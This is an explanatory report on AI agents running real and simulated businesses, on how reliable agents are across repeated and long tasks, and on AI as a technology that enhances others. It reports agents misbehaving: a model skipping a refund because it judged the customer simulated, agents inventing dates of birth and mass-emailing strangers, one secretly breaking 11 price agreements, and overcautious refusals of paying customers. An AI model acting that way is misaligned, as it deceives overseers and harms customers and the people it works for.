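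The daily ordering went badly. The agent bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the deadline, so the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026), a summary of a talk by an Andon Labs founder, reports that the agent also often agreed when customers asked for absurd discounts, even of 99%.

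By May the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of goods and had less than $5,000 left of its budget of more than $21,000, though the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) notes that much of the money went to one-time setup costs. Andon Labs then replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly to see what would change.

The new model was much harder to trick. It also tracked stock more closely, down to the box, and asked the staff why customers had not ordered more. But it was sometimes too suspicious. When someone with 17,000 followers offered to promote the café for free items, it refused, although ZenML's summary describes the offer as clearly valuable.

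The agent still forgot things. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that when a reporter visited in June, most of the menu was unavailable because the agent had not ordered the ingredients. It had also accepted a booking for a 150-person event without telling the staff, and arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key and nobody was there to open the door.

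The café remained unprofitable. Tuutti (2026) reported that November, in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, that it usually has fewer than ten purchases a day and that on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in.

This doesn't show that the newer model is a worse manager. Gemini ran the café during the opening weeks, when press coverage brought in curious visitors, and GPT-5.5 took over a business that had already spent most of its money. And with only one café, nobody can repeat the same months with a different model. The change in how the agent handled tricksters is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on how many customers came.

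### What a simulation supplies

The best agents do much better in simulated businesses. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs an imaginary vending machine for a year, choosing stock, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers and paying daily fees. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that the simulation includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra leads with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

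The gaps between models are wider when the simulated companies are more complicated. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), 12 models ran a startup for a simulated year, managing employees and choosing contracts, some of them from clients who tried to cheat. Only three models consistently ended with more than their starting capital of $200,000. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, finished with $1.27 million on average.

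*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a longer test built at Princeton, gives agents a fictional startup to run for 500 simulated days. The agent writes Python code to query the company's databases, set prices, plan budgets, buy marketing and use social media. It has to plan over a long period, collect information from unreliable sources, adapt when conditions change and keep many decisions consistent, which are skills that other benchmarks measure separately. A price cut, for example, may require more marketing now and a smaller budget later. Chen and colleagues conclude that current models still struggle to do all this together, though they are becoming good at short, separate tasks.

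Competition makes the job harder still. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) put eight companies in one market and let them adapt to one another for 500 simulated days. Most of the AI chief executives had negative average returns. Some made a profit for their own company while the market as a whole lost money.

All these simulations give the agent a business that can work, which a founder normally has to find. A simulated vending machine already has a product people buy and customers who pass by, so the agent only has to manage it well. In Andon Labs' 15 real businesses, the agents had to find demand that might not exist.

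Simulations also have advantages that the real trials lacked. The agent has full access, so when it changes a price in CEO-Bench, the software carries out the command. It doesn't have to prove to a website that it is human or give a bank its date of birth. A simulated year takes only as long as running the model, and researchers can restart from the same conditions and average the results.

Actions in a simulation have no real consequences, and some models detect this. ZenML's summary describes a case in which Claude Fable reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customer was simulated and nobody would be hurt. To reduce this problem, Andon Labs copies the state of an agent running a real business and continues from there in a simulation. Researchers can run many copies through the same situation. Because the copied agent has a history of real customers, it has almost no way to tell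 at first that anything has changed, though it isn't clear how long this lasts.

### Where the failures come from

The failures in these trials fall into five main types: memory loss, difficulty finding demand, excessive caution, gullibility and harmful shortcuts. They have different causes, and better models would fix only some of them.

Memory loss seems to be mainly a problem with the harness. Andon Labs suspects that the Stockholm agent bought too many supplies because its earlier orders had dropped out of its context. At the company's San Francisco shop, the AI manager also forgot a staff policy it had written. In *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Stan (2026) reports that someone had to remind it of its own rules before it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. A harness that showed the current stock before every order would have prevented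 most of the rubber glove purchases. This fits the evidence from ARC-AGI-3, where two memory settings nearly tripled a model's score on the public games. But the model is probably part of the problem too, since an agent that can write files could keep a list, as a human manager with a bad memory would.

The agents' difficulty finding demand has several causes that are hard to separate. Bot detectors and failed logins kept the agents in the Bottleneck trials away from nearly all potential customers, so even a perfect salesperson would have struggled. The Andon Labs agents could advertise and did make sales, but Claude turned a smaller share of its visitors into customers than a typical business does, which suggests that its products or websites were weaker. Some errors were plainly the model's. When asked to justify the Stockholm café's opening hours, GPT replied that sales were highest during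 those hours, without recognising that the café couldn't make sales while it was closed. The San Francisco shop also seems to have misjudged what people want. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) links to a reporter's account of a shop with no customers and nothing useful to buy.

A model's skill at business also depends on its training. Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on Vending-Bench than Opus 4.7 because, according to ZenML's summary, Anthropic removed a part of the training aimed at business skills. So a model's general ability is not enough to predict how it will run a company, and a developer could presumably improve the results by training the model in business skills.

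Excessive caution comes from the model, but the rules of a test can reward it. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses, which was partly reasonable because accepting terms is a legal act and it may have been unclear whether the agent had the authority. It also filed 21 requests for human help in a trial meant to run without any, and it mistakenly turned away paying customers because it interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule too strictly. A ranking by profit over 77 hours hides the harm this does, since a business can't lose much if it spends little. Many of Bottleneck's agents were even less active. Nearly all of them chose to sleep for most of the trial, one for more than 40 hours without a break.

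Gullibility also comes mostly from the model, since Andon Labs reduced it in Stockholm by switching models. It has been a persistent problem in AI-run shops. Anthropic says employees talked an early version of its office shop, run by a modified Claude, into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. Wall Street Journal reporters got another vending agent to give away all its stock. The behavior of the café's two models suggests that gullibility and excessive caution are related. Training a model to resist tricks can also make it refuse good offers, because an influencer asking for free coffee looks a lot like someone trying to trick the agent. The harness could also help. For example, if the payment software rejected any discount above 20%, customers could not talk the agent into a larger one.

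Harmful shortcuts are the most serious type because they harm strangers. They resemble reward hacking in training. Account barriers helped cause some of them. In the first Bottleneck trial, the agent paid for testers after failing to place advertisements, and in the second, the agents sent invoices after reaching limits on their email. But the agent running on Grok emailed job seekers without first trying any other marketing. The instructions to maximize growth or money probably contributed too. Still, the agents chose the methods themselves, and other models behaved better in similar situations. When sign-up forms in the Andon Labs trial asked for a date of birth, Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to because that would be a false statement about identity.

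Rules against specific shortcuts can work. Andon Labs banned unsolicited sales messages, and Faisal's account of the trial mentions no mass emailing. But nobody can list every shortcut in advance. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, in a simulated contest between vending businesses, agreed on prices with its competitors and then secretly undercut them, breaking 11 agreements and winning. The simulation had no bot detectors or locked accounts, so removing such barriers would not be enough to make agents behave well.

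### The missing human comparison

None of the real-money trials had a human baseline. Nobody gave experienced founders $1,000, the same rules and 77 hours, so we don't know how many would have made a profit. The 4% figure for purchases comes from ordinary businesses, many of which have had years to improve their websites and gain customers' trust. CEO Arena compares each agent with a standard set of decisions in the same company, which is useful for ranking agents but doesn't show how a person would do. Hong's test at Epoch AI, which no model passed, comes closest to a human standard, but its tasks were research work.

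Without a baseline, agents could look better or worse than they are. The café's computing costs exceeded a day's revenue, but with ten purchases, a human manager's wages probably would have too. In that case the main problem is the lack of customers, and it is hard to know whether a person would have found more in the same location.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, believes that an agent can already run one small business about as well as people could. He told Fortune (2026) that after a year the vending machine in Anthropic's office was doing so well that he didn't "actually think humans can do much better". The same experiment had begun with the tungsten cubes, so the improvement is striking. But the claim is his own judgment about his company's project, not a measured comparison. An office vending machine is also an unusually easy business, because its customers walk past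 every day and can tell the agent what they want to buy.

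## Reliability over repeated and long tasks

AI agents often fail at tasks they have done correctly before, and they fail more often as tasks get longer. Researchers at Princeton University found that agents' accuracy rose sharply between 2024 and 2026 while their reliability rose much less. A person has to check the work of an agent that fails unpredictably, and checking can use up much of the time the agent saves. Retries, tests and second models help, but mostly where errors are easy to detect and undo.

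### Two agents with the same average

Suppose an office gets 100 kinds of booking request, and two agents each handle 70% of them correctly. The steady agent gets the same 70 kinds right every time and the other 30 wrong. The erratic agent has a 70% chance of success on each attempt, whatever the request. If the office repeats every request five times, the steady agent succeeds all five times on 70 kinds, and the erratic agent on only about 17, since 0.7⁵ is 0.168.

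The office can give the steady agent the 70 kinds of booking it handles well and do the rest itself, but it can't divide the work this way with the erratic agent, because any booking might be wrong. Narayanan makes the same comparison in a conference speech, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), and says that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between the two.

Real agents are somewhere in between. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, has run many agents several times on the same tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that other researchers found 83% of these sets of runs were unanimous, meaning all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Much of the failure is therefore consistent across runs, though a good deal of it still varies from one run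 to the next.

### How the Princeton researchers measured reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, first released in February 2026) takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want refunds or changed bookings. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

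| Dimension | What the researchers did | What they scored |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | How far the outcome, the actions and the cost stayed the same |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and injected faults into about 20% of tool calls | Accuracy under each change, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Asked the agent afterwards how confident it was, from 0 to 100 | How well its confidence matched its success |
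| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules in each run | How often agents broke rules, and how serious the harm was |

If a share p of the runs on a task succeed, the score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)². With five runs, the score is 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. Over many runs, the steady agent would score 1 and the erratic agent 0.16.

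The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% could still have a high average.

### What the scores show

Narayanan says this overall score rose by only "five or ten percentage points" across models released over about 24 months, while accuracy rose sharply. The score is an index, not a success rate, so a rise from 0.75 to 0.85 doesn't mean that an agent completes 10% more tasks.

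Some of the slow rise comes from how the researchers built the index. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists accuracies from 17% to 80% and reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. Twelve of the 15 agents score at least 0.92 for robustness, so this third of the index had almost no room to improve. The outcome formula also gives high scores for consistent failure. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 on it, higher than every other agent except the four with the best overall reliability. When a model improves from always failing at a task to succeeding half the time, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.

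The underlying results still show weaknesses. The most accurate agent scored 0.85 for consistent outcomes, which means its results varied between runs on roughly a fifth of the tasks. Agents usually chose similar types of action in each run but in a different order. They handled server errors well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers rephrased an instruction without changing its meaning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

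Newer models estimate their overall success rate better than older ones did, but their confidence is a much less reliable guide to which particular answers are wrong. An agent that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. On τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were the only models whose accuracy improved even modestly when their lowest-confidence tasks were left out.

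The researchers later corrected two problems in the February version. Its consistency formula gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, and some agents could find GAIA's answers in a file or on the web. They also added four newer models. All four were more accurate than their predecessors, but two of them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were no more reliable on GAIA. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out too late for the study, so the best agents may now be more reliable than the ones it tested.

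AI systems fail often on other tests too. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports a trial of 18 models on routine business tasks, in which GPT-5.5 succeeded in all five attempts on 52% of tasks and reached about 60% under the most generous scoring. The small gap suggests that most of the model's failures were on tasks it could never do. Rubio-Licht's *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (2026) reports that agents running on leading models failed to complete four in ten tasks on ShellBench, a set of 100 everyday tasks with short requests and messy files.

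### The constant-failure-rate model

Long tasks give an agent more chances to fail. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of this, based on radioactive decay. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would need for the work. If it succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, its chance of success on a task of length t is

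S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

If h is 10 hours, the agent has about a 6.7% chance of failing in each hour of work. It succeeds on 25% of 20-hour tasks, because it has to get through two 10-hour stretches, each with a 50% chance of success. Doubling the length of a task always squares the chance of success.

To find the longest task that an agent completes with probability p, solve the formula for t:

t = h × log₂(1/p)

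If h is 10 hours, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a 10-hour task. It reaches 80% success only on tasks of up to about 3.2 hours, and 99% only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes.

The model would be exactly right if a task were a chain of small steps, each with an independent chance of ending the attempt. Ord found that it fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks of 59 minutes. From that figure, Ord's formula predicts 80% success on tasks of 19 minutes, while METR estimated 15 minutes.

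### Where the model breaks down

An error doesn't have to end an attempt, because an agent can notice and fix it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much more often than GPT-4, which tended to repeat failed actions.

Fixing errors doesn't by itself change the shape of Ord's curve. An agent that fixes 80% of its errors throughout a task cuts its failure rate to a fifth and makes h five times as long. The shape changes if errors become rarer or easier to fix as the work goes on. For example, a programmer who has already set up a project and written tests will catch later mistakes sooner.

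In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that seemed to show such a pattern. It adds a number k to the formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is the original model, and if k is below 1, the failure rate falls during the task. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With h again at 10 hours, the change makes a large difference:

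| | Constant rate (k = 1) | Falling rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 99% success | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Longest task with 80% success | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% |

Agents do better on very long tasks than the original model implies, but worse on short ones. Estimates of the longest task they can complete with 99% success are very uncertain. Ord notes that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the falling-rate formula and gives an estimate about 20 times as long.

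The falling rate may also be an illusion caused by mixing easy and hard tasks. If half of all tasks have a high constant failure rate and half have a low one, nearly all the successes at longer lengths come from the easier half. The overall curve then flattens even though no agent became less likely to fail as it worked. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, and Zhao proves that a curve of success against task length can't rule it out. METR's data therefore don't show that agents recover from errors better late in a task.

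Zhao's experiments also cast doubt on an assumption behind both formulas, that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao gave two open models short and long versions of the same problems. In the long version, which had twice as many steps, the models were less accurate even on the early steps that both versions shared. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. The tasks were artificial, but the results suggest that a long job can be harder from the start.

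### What checking costs

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own. A person using an assistant sees each mistake before it has any effect, but has to spend time checking the work.

Suppose a report takes a person T minutes to write, an agent gets it right with probability p, and checking takes c minutes. If the person spots every error and rewrites each bad report from scratch, the average time per report is

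c + (1 − p) × T

If a report takes a person 60 minutes to write and 10 minutes to check, and an agent gets it right 90% of the time, using the agent takes an average of 16 minutes of the person's time per report. The check takes 10 minutes, and redoing the one report in ten that is wrong adds an average of 6. The agent therefore saves 44 minutes. If the check takes 45 minutes because the person has to look up every source, the total is 51 minutes and the agent saves only nine.

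Making an agent more reliable saves a limited amount of time as long as a person checks everything. Raising its success rate from 90% to 99% cuts the average time from 16 minutes to 10.6, and even a perfect agent would leave 10 minutes of checking. The larger gain comes when the agent is reliable enough for the person to stop checking.

That point depends on the cost of a missed error. If putting one right later costs L minutes, checking pays when

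c < (1 − p) × (L − T)

In the example with the 10-minute check, an agent that is right 90% of the time needs checking if a missed error would lose the office more than 160 minutes. That threshold rises to about 18 hours at 99% and about 168 hours at 99.9%. In *New Paper*, a post about their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that unsupervised high-stakes work needs a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it.

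Consistency matters as well as average accuracy. Suppose an office has 100 one-hour tasks, each of which takes 10 minutes to check, and both agents get 70 right. The steady agent fails on the same kinds of task each time, so the office does those 30 by hand and doesn't check the rest, which takes 30 hours. The erratic agent could fail on any task, so the office spends almost 17 hours checking and 30 hours redoing failures, or about 47 hours in all. To get the full benefit of the steady agent, though, the office has to learn which tasks it can do and keep checking occasionally in case that changes.

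Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of long professional tasks, with a pass rate of 45.9%, but it scores 77.4% when partial work counts. Work that is nearly right may take only a few minutes to fix, but someone still has to check all of it to find the errors.

Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software developer's job before AI agents. The rest includes finding out what customers want and understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. If agents made the coding instant and changed nothing else, a project would still take about two-thirds as long.

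### Retries, tests and second models

One reply is that a company can improve reliability without waiting for a better model, by running the agent several times, testing the results and having another model review them. The Princeton study used one harness per benchmark, so it doesn't show how reliable an agent could be in a system designed for reliability.

If a checker can identify correct answers, three independent attempts raise the erratic agent's success rate from 70% to 97%, while the steady agent stays at 70% however many times it tries. Real agents gain less from retries than the erratic agent does, as GPT-5 Pro's two runs on FrontierMath showed.

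Checks during a long task can save a lot of work. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive cost model, compares a person's cost, which grows in proportion to the length of a task, with an agent's cost per successful result. Suppose an agent with an h of 10 hours must restart a 40-hour task whenever it fails. Under the constant-rate model, it needs 16 attempts on average, or 640 hours of work if each attempt runs to the end. Dividing the task into four equal parts and testing each one before going on reduces the average to 80 hours.

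The saving is smaller if the failure rate falls during a task. With k at 0.6, the undivided task takes about 197 hours on average, and the divided one still takes 80. *On economics of a s i agents* attributes this to each fresh agent starting again at the high initial failure rate. The method also requires a task that divides cleanly and a good test for each part, which is common in programming but much less so in running a café.

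A second model can reduce the number of results that a person has to read. Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 reports contain errors, and a reviewing model flags eight of those but also flags nine good reports. A person then checks 17 reports instead of 100, and two faulty reports go unchecked.

Using a second model as a reviewer works less well if both models tend to miss the same errors. If the reviewer can't detect five of the 10 errors and catches four of the other five, six errors get through instead of two. Rabanser and colleagues warn that language models often share training data and fail in similar ways, so a reviewer may miss exactly the errors that matter. Fixed rules in the harness, such as a cap on discounts, avoid this problem but catch only the errors that somebody foresaw.

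The reply is therefore strongest for work like programming, where tests are easy to run and a failed attempt does no damage. It is weaker for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments and emails. A harness can hold such actions until a person approves them, but this brings back the need for a person to check the agent's work.

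## How AI adds to other technologies

An unreliable agent can still be useful to a person who checks its work. This is one reason to call AI an enhancing technology, meaning one that has its main effects by making other technologies and their users more effective. The best argument for this view is that earlier powerful technologies needed new buildings, skills, habits and laws before they changed much, and improving the technology did not supply these. This argument would hold even if AI were very reliable.

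### General-purpose technologies

Economists call steam power, electricity and the computer general-purpose technologies. In 1995 Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the term its standard definition: a technology that many parts of the economy use, that keeps improving for a long time, and that makes inventors more productive in the fields that adopt it. Cheap electric motors, for example, made it worthwhile to invent the domestic washing machine.

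New uses raise demand for the technology, which pays for improvements, which make more uses possible. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also argued that this cycle can be delayed. The technology's makers and the people inventing uses for it benefit from each other's work, but neither group earns the full value of its own, so both tend to invest too little.

In 2018 the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that, as a source of military power, AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon. A torpedo has one use, but armies put combustion engines in trucks, tanks and aircraft. The engine's effect on war depended on what they built around it and how well they reorganised to use it. On this view, a country's gains from AI depend largely on how well it adopts the technology.

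The comparison between AI and the combustion engine is good, but it doesn't show that AI will only assist people. The engine made drivers and farmers much more productive, and it also replaced nearly all working horses.

### The slow electrification of factories

The best-known example of delay comes from the economic historian Paul David's 1990 study of how American factories adopted electricity. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but large productivity gains took about 40 years to appear.

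In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. The machines had to stand near the shaft, so owners built factories with several floors, laid out around the power supply. The first owners to adopt electricity often replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shaft and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

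The large gains from electricity in factories came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then build single-story factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *AI as Normal Technology* that this also gave workers more autonomy and required different hiring and training, which each industry had to work out by experiment.

If power makes up 5% of a factory's costs, a motor that halves the cost of power saves 2.5% of total costs. A new layout that makes everything else 20% cheaper saves 19%, but someone has to think of the layout and pay for the building.

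Steam was also slow to produce gains. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that Britain's gains from steam came only after 1830. This was partly because steam-powered industries were at first such a small part of the economy that even fast growth in them barely affected the total.

AI may well spread faster than this. A company can start using a new model in an afternoon, without putting up a building. But a company that keeps its old procedures and has the model do one step of them is in much the same position as the factory owner who kept the shaft and belts.

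### Four stages with different speeds

In an April 2025 essay, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan write that they expect AI to change the economy as much as electricity did, but over decades, because a new capability has to pass through several stages before it has much effect. Narayanan's slides on the same argument, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example, a measure and some obstacles for each stage.

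| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of people with and without the product | Unreliability, and the work of turning a demonstration into a product |
| Early use | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Time to learn, and safety |
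| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, and changing laws and norms |

Benchmarks measure only the first stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions.

An AI method can go wrong when it is turned into a product. Epic made a program for hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already suspected.

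Many people can take up a new technology early on without using it much. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. A guide to the essay, published in September 2025 in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, gives another example. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

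The later stages also hold back the earlier ones, because developers need real use to find out what fails. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, took only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any person. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because a crash can kill someone, so developers could expand each round of testing only a little.

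The guide says that this argument does not assume slow progress in AI models. The authors expect slow effects even if capabilities improve quickly, so they think neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should affect support for their view. The proofs of November 2026 therefore don't refute it. This also makes the view hard to test, since evidence against it has to come from workplaces, where change is slow to measure.

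### The bottleneck formula

A simple formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, explains why speeding up one part of a process can have little effect on the whole. Suppose a process takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share s of it k times as fast. That share now takes s/k, and the rest still takes 1 − s. The whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If s is 0.4 and k is 10, the new time is 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64, so the process is about 1.56 times as fast. The table gives the gain for other values.

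| Share that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When AI speeds up 40% of the work, making it ten times better at those tasks adds almost nothing, while extending it to more of the work helps far more. The forecast of slow effects therefore depends mainly on s, the share of work that AI speeds up, staying well below 1.

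Suppose, for example, that developing a new drug takes four years to find a promising molecule and test it in the laboratory, then six years for trials in people and the regulator's review. If AI makes the laboratory stage ten times as fast, that stage takes about five months, and the total falls from ten years to 6.4. Even if the laboratory stage took no time, the trials and review would still take six years.

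AI could also help with the trials by finding suitable patients and preparing documents. If it also made two of those six years of work go ten times as fast, the total would fall to 4.6 years. For most of the remaining four years, patients would be taking the drug while doctors waited to see its effects. Kapoor and Narayanan call this a hard limit. Experiments on people have social costs, and they think societies should not let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly.

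The formula leaves out improvements in quality, which can make an enhancing technology very valuable even if it doesn't speed up the process. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter human trials succeeds, and AI raises that to two in ten by picking better molecules. Each trial takes just as long, but a company now needs an average of five attempts for each successful drug instead of ten.

The formula also helps interpret the 2024 survey. Kapoor and Narayanan report that AI use raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points, a quarter of the share of hours in which people used it. This implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time in those hours. If it had done all of that work instantly, the gain would still have been at most about 3.6%. That limit depends on the share of hours, which is surely larger now.

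Faster work doesn't always produce more of what people want. The guide argues that AI tends to speed up steps that earlier technology had already made fast, while the real bottlenecks are regulation and other outside constraints. It adds that in law, competition can cancel the gain. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many documents, each has to read twice as many, and the dispute may not end any sooner.

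### AI in breast cancer screening

The Swedish MASAI trial shows how AI, a machine and a specialist can share a job. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary breast screening or screening with AI support. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

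In ordinary Swedish screening, two breast radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. In the trial described in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the scan stayed the same, but an AI then gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. A radiologist still looked at every image, and the AI helped decide where a second reading would be most useful.

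The table combines the trial's final results with figures from an earlier analysis of the same trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports the earlier figures.

| Result | With AI support | Ordinary reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
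| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI did not lower specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly clears, so it did not cause more false alarms. The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, from two readings per mammogram to about 1.12. Ignoring any time spent on disputed cases, this means roughly 12% of mammograms had a second reader.

The effect of AI support on interval cancers, which are found between screenings, is less certain. These cancers were missed at screening or grew soon afterwards, and they tend to be more aggressive. There were 82 with AI support and 93 without, a fall of 12%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The result did meet the trial's goal of showing that AI support was no more than 20% worse than ordinary reading. Fewer of the interval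 cancers were invasive with AI support (75 compared with 89), which is encouraging, but this comparison was descriptive.

Roughly two-thirds of the rise in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening, and only a third from having fewer interval cancers afterwards. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI support, that is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If AI support had found the additional cancers but left the interval rate at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%.

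Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would apparently not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and finding those early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, and finding such cancers is called overdiagnosis. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

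The value of the lighter workload depends on what is scarce. If reading makes up 20% of the cost of a screening programme, cutting it by 44% saves about 9% of the total. But Lund University says that breast radiologists are in short supply. Where that shortage leaves scanners idle, the same radiologists could read about 79% more mammograms.

The trial also shows why the later stages take time. Nearly five years passed between the first participant's enrollment and the final results, and two of those years were follow-up that no AI could have shortened. Meanwhile, the software's maker released a newer version. On past mammograms, the new version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the trial version, but it did no better on interval cancers.

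Installing such software may be quick by comparison. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, calls the bar for starting "rather low", and many Swedish regions have already begun. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a harder case, in which researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 British screening sites without letting it affect any patient's care. The new images differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the scores at which the system raised an alarm.

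MASAI supports the view that AI enhances other technologies, because the AI made the scanner and the first radiologist more effective. But it also replaced the second radiologist in nearly nine in ten readings.

### Whether agents can supply the missing parts

An AI agent can do at least some of the work of fitting itself into a company, which an electric motor could not do in a factory. The agent can write the software that connects it to other systems, draft new procedures and produce training material. *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' analysis of the essay's assumptions, raises this possibility. Earlier technologies forced people to restructure their jobs, whereas AI might adapt to existing ones. Second Thoughts adds that fast adopters could drive cautious firms out of business, so the average firm's speed of adoption may matter less than it did with electricity.

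In terms of the formula, the objection is that s can rise toward 1. Some evidence of this already exists at the product stage. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in 2025 that people would still have to write most of the ordinary code around a model, as they do for the systems that recommend posts on social media. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, answers that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had by then written about 90% of its own code.

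Some medical AI already works without a specialist. Sánchez describes a trial with 900 diabetic patients in which a program looked for eye damage and no eye specialist checked the images. The program correctly identified 87.2% of those who had damage and 90.7% of those who didn't.

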